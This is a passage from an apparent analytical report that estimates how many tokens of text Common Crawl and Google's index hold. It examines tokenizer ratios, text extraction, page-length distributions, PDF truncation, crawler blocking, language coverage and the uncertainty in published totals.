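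About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so the average for the whole web should be below 4. As a rough calculation, suppose that English makes up 45% of the text at 4.4 bytes per token and that everything else averages 2.5. The quantity to average is tokens per byte, because the formula multiplies by it:

T = 0.45 / 4.4 + 0.55 / 2.5 = 0.32 tokens per byte,

or 3.1 bytes per token. A page with 7,000 bytes of text would then have about 2,260 tokens, 29% more than Villalobos and colleagues' central figure.

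The measurements in *DataComp-LM* suggest an even lower ratio. Its WET pages averaged 6,580 characters and 2,824 tokens, or 2.3 characters per token. If those pages averaged between 7,000 and 8,200 bytes, the ratio was 2.5 to 2.9 bytes per token. The tokenizer explains part of this. It was probably GPT-NeoX's, which *DataComp-LM* used for its full collection. That tokenizer's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens leaves little room for languages other than English. Tokenizers with more room for them have higher ratios. For Chinese poetry, Villalobos and colleagues found a ratio of 2.17 with the tokenizer of the French model Mixtral and 3.22 with that of Command R+, a multilingual model.

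A better tokenizer can therefore shrink a stock measured in tokens, even though the amount of text stays the same. Comparing the stock with the size of a training set makes sense only if both figures use similar tokenizers.

The estimate of 1,750 tokens per page has two errors that partly cancel. Counting menus as text makes it too high, and applying an English ratio to every language makes it too low. As a result, the estimate lies between the 2,824 tokens that *DataComp-LM* found in the average WET page and the 1,200 to 1,330 that remain after extraction with Resiliparse. As an estimate of the main text alone, 1,750 is about 30–45% too high.

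### A check against the snapshot files

Common Crawl doesn't publish the average length of a page's text, but anyone can work out a rough value from its release announcements. In June 2026, Foppiano and colleagues reported 5.69 TiB of compressed WET files for 2.10 billion pages:

5.69 × 1.0995 trillion bytes / 2.10 billion pages ≈ 2,980 compressed bytes per page.

October's figures give the same result to within a few bytes. Converting this to an amount of plain text requires knowing how much Common Crawl's compression shrinks the files.

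We can infer the compression ratio from an older project. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built a multilingual dataset from the February 2019 snapshot. They reported that the snapshot held 24 TB of uncompressed text, and they grouped its WET files into 1,600 shards of 5 GB each, or 8 TB in total. These figures are consistent only if the shards were compressed to a third of their original size. The paper doesn't state this ratio, but a factor of about three is normal for text.

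At that ratio, the average page in June 2026 had about 8,900 bytes of text, or 7,400 at a ratio of 2.5. A few hundred of these bytes are a short header that WET files include for each page.

The 2019 snapshot supports a similar value. Wenzek and colleagues say that a snapshot had about 3 billion pages, so 24 TB works out to 8,000 bytes per page. They also report about 1.6 million documents per shard, which gives 2.56 billion pages in total, or 9,400 bytes per page.

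The archive's totals give a third check. According to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on training an Arabic language model, the WET files from 2013 to 2024 take up 751 TB. Based on the totals for early 2023 and September 2026, Common Crawl made roughly 280 billion captures from 2013 to 2024. That is about 2,700 compressed bytes of text per capture, or about 8,000 bytes uncompressed.

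By the same totals, the average capture took up about 21,000 bytes in the compressed WARC files from 2013 to 2024 and 43,000 in June 2026, while the text per page grew by only about a tenth. The higher limit on file size since March 2025 explains some of the increase, but most of it is probably code. Villalobos and colleagues put the whole page at 10 to 20 times the size of its text, and the ratio was about 21 in June 2026.

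All of these checks give an average of 7,400 bytes of text or more per page, so the 7,000 that Villalobos and colleagues used is a little low for 2026. At their growth rate of 2–4% a year, the 8,200 bytes of 2021 would have grown to between 9,100 and 10,000 by 2026, which is higher than the estimate from the June files. A value of 8,000 to 9,000 seems reasonable for text with menus included. That is at most 30% above 7,000, a much smaller change than removing the menus makes.

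### Why pages in a cleaned dataset look so short

Villalobos and colleagues also counted tokens directly on 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb, an English dataset made by extracting text from Common Crawl pages with Trafilatura, filtering it and removing duplicates. These pages averaged 621 to 653 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. This is just over a third of the 1,750 tokens in their main estimate, which also describes Common Crawl pages.

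The difference could come from extraction, which shortens each page, or from selection, which changes which pages are in the average. *DataComp-LM* ran Trafilatura and the WET parser on the same sample, so its results isolate the effect of extraction. The average page was 6,580 characters with the WET parser and 2,901 with Trafilatura, a factor of 2.27. Dividing 1,750 tokens by that factor gives about 770. Selection and everything else would account for only the remaining drop from 770 to about 640.

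Selection appears to matter even less when page length is measured in characters. At 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token, the RefinedWeb pages averaged about 2,700 characters, 7% fewer than Trafilatura's unfiltered output. Filtering may still affect page length, because dropping nearly empty pages raises the average while deleting repeated passages lowers it, and the two effects can largely offset each other. The samples also differ in language, since the *DataComp-LM* sample has pages in every language and RefinedWeb is English.

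Selection affects the number of pages far more than their average length. Li and colleagues had 193 billion tokens left after extracting with Resiliparse, about 2.5% of the 7.85 trillion originally in the pool. The average page can't have become anything like 40 times shorter, so most of the loss must come from pages that the filters or duplicate removal discarded entirely.

Multiplying the 640 tokens of a RefinedWeb page by the number of pages in Google's index would therefore give neither the raw stock nor the usable stock. The result leaves out menus and many of the extra tokens that text in other languages takes, all of which belong in the raw stock. It also assumes every indexed page is good enough for RefinedWeb, so it can't be used as the usable stock.

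*CCNet* is a useful historical check because Wenzek and colleagues cleaned their text in a completely different way. They started from the WET files and deleted paragraphs that appeared on more than one page. Before comparing paragraphs, they lowercased the text, replaced digits with zeros, and removed punctuation and accents. Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text. A menu appears on every page of a site, so this procedure removes most menus without analysing the HTML. It also removes cookie warnings, contact details and articles copied across several sites.

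After this step, Wenzek and colleagues had 532 billion English tokens in 706 million documents, or 754 tokens per document. That is close to the RefinedWeb figure, even though they used no extractor and did not drop pages for poor quality. It also roughly fits the size of the original files. If 30% of a page's 8,000 bytes remains, the page has 2,400 bytes, or 600 tokens at the English rate of 4 bytes per token.

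The average of 754 again covers only the documents that survived. The snapshot had about 3 billion pages, but only 1.5 billion remained, because the others had no text left or no clearly identifiable language. If 45% of the original pages were in English, there were 1.35 billion of them, and the 532 billion tokens average about 390 per English page that Common Crawl fetched.

### Why the average must be a mean

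The formula must use the mean page length, because the total is the number of pages multiplied by the mean. The median, which is the length of the middle page when pages are sorted by length, describes a typical page better but gives the wrong total. For example, five pages with 100, 200, 300, 400 and 9,000 tokens have 10,000 tokens in total. Multiplying their mean of 2,000 by five gives that total, while multiplying their median of 300 by five gives only 1,500.

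Real pages are about this uneven. In the archive of German university websites, Idahl and colleagues found a median of 337 tokens per distinct HTML text. But the 111.3 million texts had 229.6 billion tokens in total, so the mean was about 2,060. Multiplying the median by the number of texts would give 37.5 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the true total. For PDFs, the median was 1,292 tokens and the mean about 8,000.

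Much of the text is in a small number of very long documents. A quarter of all the tokens, 78 billion, came from documents with at least 131,072 tokens each. There are at most 595,000 such documents (78 billion / 131,072), less than 0.5% of the collection. Ten domains supplied 36% of the HTML tokens but only 5% of the HTML documents.

University sites probably have more long documents than the web as a whole, so the mean may not be six times the median in Common Crawl. The median is similar, however, at 422 tokens in the German part of FineWeb2, which comes from Common Crawl.

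Such uneven lengths also make the mean harder to measure, because a sample might contain too few of the longest pages. The size of this error is easy to estimate if the lengths follow a log-normal curve, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve with some standard deviation σ. Then

mean / median = e^(σ²/2).

A ratio of 6.1 implies σ² = 3.6. The standard deviation of page lengths is then √(e^(σ²) − 1) times the mean, or about 6 times. The typical error of an average over n pages is that standard deviation divided by √n. One WARC file from October 2026, with 21,600 captures, would give the mean to within about 4%, and ten files to within 1.3%. The real tail may be longer than a log-normal curve allows, but even an error several times larger would matter less than the choice of extractor.

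A more common mistake is to combine a mean with the wrong number of pages. In the German archive, for example, 58% of the HTML captures yielded too little text for Idahl and colleagues to keep. If the other 42% averaged 1,000 tokens, the average over all captures would be a little above 420. Google's index presumably also has many pages with almost no text, so the mean in the formula has to include them.

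### Long PDFs and the file-size limit

PDFs vary even more than web pages in how much text they contain, and Common Crawl's limit on file size affects the longest ones most. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 snapshot. Unusually, the collection's makers had returned to the original websites to download complete copies of the files that Common Crawl had cut off, so Foppiano could compare what the archive had kept with what it had lost.

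Among the PDFs with any text, 3.02% held half of the tokens, and 15.54% held 80%. PDFs of three pages or fewer made up 46% of the collection but only 6.5% of its text. To check whether the token-counting software had caused this pattern, Foppiano looked at page counts from a different program. Pages were almost as concentrated, and 3.98% of the documents held half of them.

The 1 MiB limit in force until March 2025 cut off 23% of the PDFs, but those PDFs contained 63% of the text.

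A truncated PDF rarely yields even the text in its first part, because the table that locates a PDF's contents is usually at the end of the file. Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and tried two widely used programs on the fragments. PDFium could not open 97% of them and recovered 1.4% of the text. PyMuPDF rebuilt the missing table and opened 99%, but most of these files were empty, and it recovered 11.4% of the text. Altogether, the limit removed 55–62% of the collection's text.

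Foppiano also applied the current 5 MiB limit to the same PDFs to see how much it would have helped:

| Limit | PDFs cut off | Text in those PDFs | Text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 23.06% | 63.08% | 55–62% |
| 5 MiB | 5.94% | 30.19% | about 26–29% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from Foppiano's other results. With the higher limit, the two programs recovered 2.4% and 13.2% of the text in the files that were still too long, so the rest of the 30.19% is lost. These files are from 2021, and today's PDFs may be larger. But Common Crawl reports cutting off 6.8% of PDFs after raising the limit, down from 25.7%, which is close to what one would expect from Foppiano's collection.

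Truncation is much less of a problem for HTML pages. The share that Common Crawl cuts off fell from 2.2% to 0.04%. No one seems to have measured how much text the old 1 MiB limit removed from them, but an HTML file larger than that is probably mostly code.

Text lost from PDFs has little effect on the average over all pages because PDFs are rare, at 0.8% of the successful fetches in an early 2023 snapshot. Foppiano's PDFs had about 4,100 words each, or roughly 5,100 tokens at 0.8 words per token. FinePDFs, the PDF dataset built from Common Crawl, has about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents, or 6,300 each. Spread over all the pages in a snapshot, complete PDFs would add only 40 to 50 tokens per page, or 3–4% of the roughly 1,300 tokens that Resiliparse finds on an average page. The 5 MiB limit still removes text equal to about 1% of that average.

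An estimate based on WET files probably misses all of the 3–4%, since Common Crawl makes those files with an HTML parser, which can't read PDFs. The correction would be larger if PDFs are more common among pages Common Crawl has never fetched.

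## Whether the missing pages resemble the crawled ones

The estimate applies the average length of Common Crawl's pages to every page in Google's index, so it assumes that the missing pages have as much text on average as the crawled ones. Writing the two groups separately gives

total = N × [s × m_in + (1 − s) × m_out]

- N is the number of indexed pages.
- s is the share of them that the archive holds.
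- m_in is the mean number of tokens on a page inside the archive.
- m_out is the mean number of tokens on an indexed page outside it.

If m_out equals m_in, the total is the usual estimate, N × m_in, regardless of s. Suppose instead that the archive holds 30% of the index, and that archived pages average 1,000 tokens and missing pages average 500. Then every 100 indexed pages contain 30 × 1,000 + 70 × 500 = 65,000 tokens, 35% less than the usual estimate of 100,000.

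The table shows the total for other values, as a percentage of the usual estimate.

| Length of missing pages compared with crawled ones | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 33% | 48% | 70% |
| Half | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| The same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One and a half times | 145% | 135% | 120% |
| Twice | 190% | 170% | 140% |

In this formula, s is the true share of indexed pages that are in the archive. It may be nearer 10% than the usual figure of 30%, which counts deleted pages. The lower s is, the more the total depends on pages that nobody has measured.

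### The case for the assumption

Villalobos and colleagues defend the assumption in a footnote. They say that Common Crawl intends its archive to be representative and crawls in much the same way as a search engine, and that an archive this large is unlikely to have a significant bias.

Common Crawl's staff were more cautious in interviews with Baack. The main crawl engineer called the data "reasonably representative", meaning that it contains a lot of relevant material, but reported understanding the web less each year. Baack concluded that the archive is not a representative sample of the web.

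Common Crawl's similarity to search engines is a better argument, because the estimate is about Google's index rather than the whole web. If Google and Common Crawl both skip obscure pages that few sites link to, omitting those pages doesn't bias the estimate. But Google's index is probably several times larger than the archive, so it must include many pages that rank too low for Common Crawl to fetch.

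The argument from size is wrong. A large sample removes random error but not bias. If m is the mean length of all indexed pages, then

m_in = m × [1 + ρ × v × √((1 − s)/s)]

Here ρ is the correlation between a page's length and whether the archive holds it (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one), and v is the standard deviation of page lengths divided by their mean. The number of pages in the archive matters only through the share s. Page lengths vary widely, and v was about 6 for the German university sites. With that v and s = 30%, a correlation of only 0.06 would make the archived pages 55% longer than the average indexed page, enough to produce the 35% error in the example above.

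### Links and page budgets

Common Crawl's preference for well-linked domains makes sites related to digitally marginalised communities less likely to be in the archive, according to Baack. Its page budgets also prevent the archive from ever having a complete copy of a large site, even Wikipedia.

The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would bring in lower-ranked pages, and so more junk. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tested how well link rank predicts quality. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, scored 3 million pages from an early 2024 snapshot with ten classifiers, programs that predict how useful a text is for training or whether it covers a topic such as science. In a simulated crawl with room for only a tenth of the pages, choosing hosts by link rank found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing them at random.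 Choosing hosts by quality, if it were known in advance, would have found 4 to 8 times as many as random choice. So low-ranked pages aren't necessarily junk, though they could still be shorter.

Page budgets probably matter more than ranking. They mainly restrict the largest sites, so most of the missing pages should be on those sites, and the average length of the missing pages depends on what kinds of sites those are.

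For each of 5.7 million hosts, Ostendorff measured coverage, the share of the addresses discovered by the crawler that it had fetched. Most hosts had nearly complete coverage, and typically 4% of their fetched pages passed a strict quality filter, compared with 20% on the hosts with the lowest coverage. Across all hosts, the correlation between coverage and quality was −0.08, and it was also slightly negative in five other crawls from 2021 to 2024.

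Ostendorff estimated that the crawler knew the addresses of 58 million good pages it hadn't fetched. Half were on hosts where it had fetched less than 20% of the known pages. British domains accounted for 23% of the missing pages, and national and regional news sites and scholarly repositories were overrepresented. These sites tend to publish long texts, which is some evidence that missing pages aren't systematically shorter.

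However, Ostendorff didn't examine any unfetched pages. The estimate assumes that they are as good as the fetched pages on the same host. This is the representativeness assumption applied to one host at a time, and it is more plausible at that level because about half of the variation in quality scores was between hosts. The estimate also covers only addresses in the crawler's database, about 25 billion in 2023, while Common Crawl (2025) says it knows of more than a trillion pages.

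The same approach could correct the average page length. Suppose the crawler has fetched all 100 pages of a small site, which average 500 tokens, and 100 of the 1,000 pages of a large site, which average 1,500. The fetched pages average 1,000 tokens. If the 900 missing pages resemble the fetched pages from the large site, the true average is about 1,410. The correction could instead lower the average if the large sites had shorter pages. A researcher could make this correction for every host using the page counts in Common Crawl's host index and the text in its WET files.

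### Pages with little text

Large online shops and video sites such as YouTube have enormous numbers of pages with hardly any text. If most of the missing pages are like these, m_out is well below m_in.

The archive also contains many thin pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 112.7 billion of 194.9 billion captures, or 58%, yielded at least 500 characters of main text with the extractor Trafilatura. The other 42% yielded less, and the measured average already includes them.

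If thin pages have no text and the others are equally long inside and outside the archive, 71% of the missing pages would have to be thin for their average length to be half that of the archived pages. The share with real text would then be 29%, compared with 58% in the archive. That difference is large but not impossible for sites with millions of product listings.

The share of pages with real text stayed between 55% and 63% in every crawl, even though the crawls differed in size and in the pages they selected. This suggests that moderate changes in selection don't alter the share much, but it is weaker evidence about pages that every crawl leaves out.

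Counting menus as text makes the difference smaller. A product page with a one-line description has the same menus and footer as the shop's other pages, so its WET text can still be long.

### Sites that block the crawler

A site can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, with two lines in its robots.txt file. A site that blocks all crawlers generally keeps its pages out of Google's index too, so the estimate doesn't have to include them. The problem is sites that allow Google's crawler but block CCBot.

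The best evidence on how common blocking is comes from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026). Surveys of blocking often start from lists of domains in Common Crawl, which leave out many of the sites that block it. Lawenda instead drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete registry of Slovak domains in October 2026 and checked which of them Common Crawl had recorded in its July to September crawls.

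Of the 7,787 domains that responded, 5,777 were missing from Common Crawl's list. Among the missing sites, 2.75% blocked CCBot by name, about eight times the 0.35% rate among listed sites. But this blocking explains very few of the absences, so most of the missing sites were probably absent because few other sites link to them.

Blocking is much more common among large and popular sites:

- Known Agents' *What is CCBot?* reports that 25% of the top sites it tracks have rules for CCBot, though a rule need not block the whole site.
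- IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* found that 41.3% of the sites it surveyed blocked CCBot from the entire site. IPTC is a standards body for the news industry, so news publishers are probably overrepresented.
- Lawenda cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found AI crawler restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most text in three training datasets, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

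Search Engine Journal reports that about 492,000 sites name CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in robots.txt, 95% of them to block it. Other sites block it without their owners having chosen to. Search Engine Journal also reports that Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025, though Lawenda says Cloudflare asks new customers whether to block them. In either case, Cloudflare can block a crawler within its own network without changing a site's robots.txt, so surveys of these files understate blocking.

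Publishers can also make legal requests. In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a list of every opt-out request it had received. Its post gives no total, but the marketing agency Digital Applied's *Publishers vs Common Crawl* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 900 publishers. The article also reports that a trade group sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026 on behalf of the Associated Press, the New York Times, Bloomberg and others.

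Blocking probably makes the estimate too low, because news articles are longer than most web pages, but the effect is likely to be modest. If a tenth of the missing pages belonged to publishers that block CCBot and were twice as long as the average crawled page, m_out would be 10% higher and the total 7% higher at s = 30%. Pages crawled before a block also stay in the archive unless Common Crawl agrees to delete them.

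### Languages

English is the main language of 45.0% of the pages in the Common Crawl releases that *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) sampled. Part of the reason is that the crawler runs on servers in the United States, so a site with several language versions may send it the English one. The main crawl engineer told Baack that, with more time and resources, the first priority would be to improve language and regional coverage.

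Nobody knows what share of the web is in English. Villalobos and colleagues cite one estimate of 58.8% and another of about 20% for 2023, from the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet. They calculate that using even the lower figure would increase the estimated number of indexed pages by a factor of only 2.25.

This factor comes from their method of estimating the size of the index from word counts. Suppose an English word appears on 2% of English pages and no others, and Google reports 2.25 billion results for it.

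1. If 45% of web pages are in English, the word is on 0.9% of all pages, and the index has 2.25 billion / 0.009 = 250 billion pages.
2. If 20% are in English, the word is on 0.4% of all pages, and the index has 2.25 billion / 0.004 = 562.5 billion pages.

The ratio is 45/20 = 2.25 for any English word. If 58.8% of pages were in English, the index would instead be 23% smaller than the first estimate.

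This reasoning requires a reference collection that is 45% English, like Common Crawl. But Villalobos and colleagues measured word frequencies in RefinedWeb, which is entirely in English. The word in the example would be on 2% of its pages, so the estimate would be 112.5 billion, the number of English pages alone. If their 250 billion is also a count of English pages, the whole index has about 560 billion pages at 45% English and 1,250 billion at 20%. The error is probably smaller than this, because names and numbers appear in every language and 1,250 billion exceeds Google's "hundreds of billions", but it could still be more than a factor of 2.25.

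The limit is also higher for tokens than for pages, because the extra pages are all in other languages. Let k be the number of tokens on an average non-English page divided by the number on an average English page. For every 45 English pages, Common Crawl has 55 others, but a web that is 20% English would have 180 others. The total number of tokens therefore rises by a factor of

(45 + 180k) / (45 + 55k)

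If pages in other languages average as many tokens as English pages (k = 1), the factor is 2.25. But tokenizers usually split text in other languages into more tokens. If pages average the same number of bytes in every language, and a token averages 4.4 bytes in English and 2.5 in other languages, k is 1.76 and the factor is 2.55. The token counts in *FLUX* suggest a larger difference, since English pages supplied only 20% to 26% of the tokens, depending on the extractor. If 45% of the pages in that comparison were in English, k was between 2.3 and 3.4, and the factor is 2.7 to 2.8. The factor can't exceed 180/55, or about 3.3, however many tokens the other pages contain.

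Most of this increase comes from N rather than page length. If another source gave the number of indexed pages, a web that is 20% English would have only 13% to 26% more tokens than the usual estimate, for the same values of k. The language imbalance is therefore a serious problem for estimates based on English word counts but a minor one for estimates based on a direct page count.

### Testing a sample against the whole

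A researcher can easily test whether part of a snapshot resembles the rest. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, did this to find out whether 1% of a snapshot can stand in for all of it. Common Crawl divides each snapshot into 100 segments, and Thompson compared every segment with its snapshot in three steps:

1. List the 100 most common file types in the whole snapshot, in order of frequency.
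2. Count how often each type appears in a segment.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of counts, which is 1 if the types come in the same order.

In four snapshots from 2019 to 2023, the average correlation was about 0.93, and the lowest for any segment was 0.85. Thompson repeated the test with languages and file lengths. Segments that matched the snapshot well on language also tended to match it on other properties, so language was the best guide for choosing a segment.

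The segments are not perfectly random, however. One kind of Microsoft Office file had 37,414 captures in the August 2019 snapshot, or about 374 per segment. Of three segments that Thompson lists, one had 354, another had 2 and the third had none. Chance can't explain differences this large, so some files must cluster in particular segments, perhaps because they come from the same site. An estimate of average page length is therefore more reliable if it uses files from many segments.

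Thompson could run this test because the whole snapshot was available for comparison. No one outside Google has the whole index, so a test of the missing pages needs a sample from somewhere else. Lawenda's registry sample is one example, but it consists of domains rather than pages, and the other four countries in the study don't publish their registries.

A researcher could measure the average length of the missing pages with a fairly small sample, by taking random pages from Google's index, discarding those in Common Crawl, and extracting the text from the rest. If page lengths vary as much as they do on German university sites, 3,600 missing pages would give the mean with a typical error of 10%. Choosing pages at random would be the main difficulty, as it is when measuring the share directly. Without such a measurement, a reasonable assumption is that missing pages are on average between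 half and one and a half times as long as crawled ones. At s = 30%, this range changes the total by up to 35% in either direction.

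## Multiplying the factors and checking the total

Villalobos and colleagues published two totals for 2024, one for Common Crawl and one for the indexed web. For Common Crawl they started from 75 billion unique URLs. With 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, the formula gives

75 billion × 7,000 / 4 = 131 trillion tokens.

The published figure is 130 trillion, with a 95% interval from 100 to 260 trillion. For the indexed web they used 250 billion pages:

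250 billion × 7,000 / 4 = 438 trillion tokens.

The published median is 510 trillion tokens, 17% more than the product, and the interval runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion. The product and the median are both raw totals, but Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the often-quoted figure of 300 trillion for poor-quality text and for repeated training on the same data.

### How a simulation can move the median

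The gap between 438 and 510 trillion comes from the way Villalobos and colleagues combined their uncertain inputs. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which works like this:

1. Describe each factor with a probability curve instead of a single number. Villalobos and colleagues used log-normal curves.
2. Draw one random value for each factor and multiply them to get a total.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times and sort the totals. The middle one is the median, and the range that contains the central 95% is the interval.

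Simulating doesn't in itself change the median. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for log-normal factors the median of the product is exactly the product of the medians. If the three medians had been 250 billion, 7,000 and 4, the simulation would have returned a median of 438 trillion (250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4).

The median moves if a factor's central value isn't in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. Bytes per token range from 2 to 5, with a central value of 4, which is twice the low end but only a fifth below the high end. A log-normal curve with 95% of its area between 2 and 5 has its median at √(2 × 5) = 3.16, so most draws are below 4. Fewer bytes per token means more tokens, so the median token count rises.

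The page count has the same problem. The logarithmic midpoint of the interval from 100 to 1,200 billion is √(100 × 1,200) ≈ 346 billion, well above 250 billion. Using the midpoints of all three ranges would give a median total of 775 trillion.

The published 510 trillion is between these two results, so the simulation probably used some mixture of central values and ranges. Keeping 250 billion pages but using the logarithmic midpoints for the other two factors gives 559 trillion. Using their ordinary midpoints instead (7,150 bytes per page and 3.5 bytes per token) gives 511 trillion, which may be a coincidence. Running the code that Villalobos and colleagues released would settle this. The choice matters little because the top of the interval is 16 times its bottom.

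### Which factor the uncertainty comes from

If the factors are independent, the variance of the total's logarithm is the sum of the variances of their logarithms. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, so the standard deviation of a factor's logarithm is

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.92.

The published ranges then give the following split:

| Factor | 95% range | High divided by low | Variance (σ²) | Share of total |
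|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 100–1,200 billion | 12 | 0.402 | 87% |
| Bytes per token | 2–5 | 2.5 | 0.055 | 12% |
| Bytes per page | 6,100–8,200 | 1.3 | 0.006 | 1% |

Together, these ranges make the top of the total's interval about 14 times the bottom, close to the published ratio of 16. Knowing the exact number of pages in Google's index would reduce the ratio to 2.6, while knowing the exact number of bytes per token would only reduce it to 12.

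These shares are only as accurate as the ranges used to calculate them. The range for bytes per page accounts for growth between 2013 and 2021 but not for the choice of extractor, which can change the result by more than a factor of two.

The interval for Common Crawl has the same omission. Setting bytes per token to 5 and then to 2, and changing nothing else, gives

75 billion × 7,000 / 5 = 105 trillion, and 75 billion × 7,000 / 2 = 263 trillion.

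This is almost exactly the published interval of 100 to 260 trillion. The interval doesn't appear to allow for error in the number of URLs, which is defensible because Common Crawl can count them to within about 1%. Leaving out the uncertainty from text extraction is harder to defend. At the 1,200 tokens per page that Resiliparse typically extracts, 75 billion URLs hold 90 trillion tokens, and at Trafilatura's 630 they hold 47 trillion. Both totals are below the interval, which is supposed to contain the answer with 95% probability.

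A fairer split of the variance would use a range for tokens per page that covers different extractors, from 630 with Trafilatura to 2,824 in the WET files. It would also let the missing pages be between 0.5 and 1.5 times as long as the crawled ones. With both treated as 95% ranges, the page count accounts for 69% of the variance, tokens per page for 25%, and the length of the missing pages for 6%. The interval then extends a factor of 4.5 in each direction, compared with 3.8 for the published ranges.

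The page count contributes the most variance because its range is so wide. If the index almost certainly had 250–400 billion pages, the range that best fits the available evidence, the page count would contribute only 7% of the variance and tokens per page 75%. Treating that range as almost certain is probably overconfident, but a better page count would soon make the definition of "text" the largest source of uncertainty.

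### The same formula with other inputs

The table below recalculates the total for the indexed web with other defensible inputs. These are illustrations, not published estimates.

The calculation uses 400 billion pages, the number a government lawyer put to a Google engineer at the trial, and 650 tokens per page, counting only the main text. The token figure is close to what Gowtham and colleagues got with Trafilatura when they compared extractors using o200k_base, a recent OpenAI tokenizer. The rows where the missing pages are shorter or longer assume that Common Crawl holds 75 billion of the indexed pages.

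| Pages | Tokens per crawled page | Length of missing pages compared with crawled ones | Total (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 1,750 | The same | 440 |
| 400 billion | 1,750 | The same | 700 |
| 250 billion | 1,750 | Half | 280 |
| 400 billion | 1,750 | One and a half times | 980 |
| 250 billion | 1,300 | The same | 325 |
| 250 billion | 650 | The same | 160 |
| 400 billion | 650 | The same | 260 |
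| 250 billion | 650 | Half | 110 |

The highest total is nine times the lowest, but not all of that difference is due to uncertainty. The rows with 650 tokens count articles without their menus, which is a different quantity from the one Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Someone interested in training data would want the smaller quantity.

Only the last row is outside the published interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, and no row is close to the upper end. Reaching 2,100 trillion tokens would take 1.2 trillion pages at 1,750 tokens each, more than the "hundreds of billions" of pages Google says are in its index. Even at 2,824 tokens per page, the average for WET pages, it would take about 740 billion pages. The upper part of the interval is therefore less plausible than the lower part.

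The row with 250 billion pages and 650 tokens per page is also more consistent than it looks. If Google's pages are longer than RefinedWeb's, which average about 640 tokens, the method behind the 250 billion figure overestimates the number of pages. Multiplying by RefinedWeb's page length should roughly cancel this error, because the number of results for a rare word depends mostly on the total amount of text, not on how it is divided into pages.

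Van den Bosch and colleagues ran tests on four collections of known size, and the results give this idea mixed support. If their reference pages averaged 477 words, like the held-out pages from the same directory, the method overestimates the number of articles in the New York Times collection by 126% but the amount of text by only 29%. For the Reuters stories, however, it underestimates the number of documents by 7% and overestimates the amount of text by 50%. Across the four collections, the worst error is smaller for text than for documents, but the text estimate is too high in three of them.

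All the totals also include text written by machines. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran two AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. It estimates that 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text in the August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from close to zero before 2022. If Google's index had the same share and these AI-generated or AI-edited pages were of average length, they would account for about 105 of the 440 trillion tokens.

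The share in Google's index could easily differ, since the share was 27.5% on the least-linked domains and 11.6% on the most central ones. It must be much lower in Common Crawl's accumulated archive, because most of its pages date from before the rise.

### Corpora built from many snapshots

Developers of training datasets have extracted the text from nearly the whole Common Crawl archive, so their totals don't rely on a sample of pages. For example, DCLM-Pool, the collection behind the DataComp-LM benchmark, holds 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents. The text comes from the snapshots released before 2023 and was extracted with Resiliparse.

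DCLM-Pool's total is higher than the 130 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues published for a later and larger archive. They counted each URL once, while DCLM-Pool includes a page's text again for every capture.

In early 2023 the archive had about 70 billion unique URLs. At DCLM-Pool's average of 1,200 tokens per document, they would contain 84 trillion tokens, about a third of the pool. At the 1,750 tokens per document that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, they would contain 123 trillion. So the two totals are compatible, and the remaining difference comes from menus and other text that Resiliparse removes.

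A newer collection starts from even more captures. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how its developers took 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024. They reused DCLM-Pool's text where they could and ran Resiliparse on the other snapshots, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. At 1,200 tokens each, that would be about 300 trillion tokens. (The match with the adjusted figure of 300 trillion is a coincidence.)

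The table shows how much the Common Crawl total depends on what one counts. The first and third rows use the published inputs, and the other rows are illustrative.

| What is counted | Number | Tokens each | Total (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique URLs in 2024, with menus | 75 billion | 1,750 | 131 |
| Unique URLs in 2024, Resiliparse | 75 billion | 1,200 | 90 |
| Captures before 2023, Resiliparse (DCLM-Pool) | 200 billion | 1,200 | 240 |
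| Captures to the end of 2024, Resiliparse | 252.6 billion | 1,200 | 303 |
| Captures to September 2026, Resiliparse | 339 billion | 1,200 | 407 |
| Unique URLs in 2026, with menus | 95–100 billion | 1,750 | 166–175 |

Writers often combine figures from different rows. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), for instance, describes Common Crawl as more than 300 billion web pages that probably contain over 100 trillion tokens. The page figure counts captures, but 100 trillion tokens would be only about 330 per capture, so the token figure makes more sense as a rough total for unique URLs.

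The developers of Olmo 3 also measured how much of the text was repeated. They first discarded spam, very short pages, pages in other languages and other unwanted documents, which removed 84.6% of the collection and left about 38.7 billion English documents. They then removed duplicates in three steps:

1. Deleting exact copies of the extracted text removed 67% of the documents and left 12.8 billion.
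2. Deleting near-copies, such as the same article with a different header on another site, removed another 23% and left 9.8 billion.
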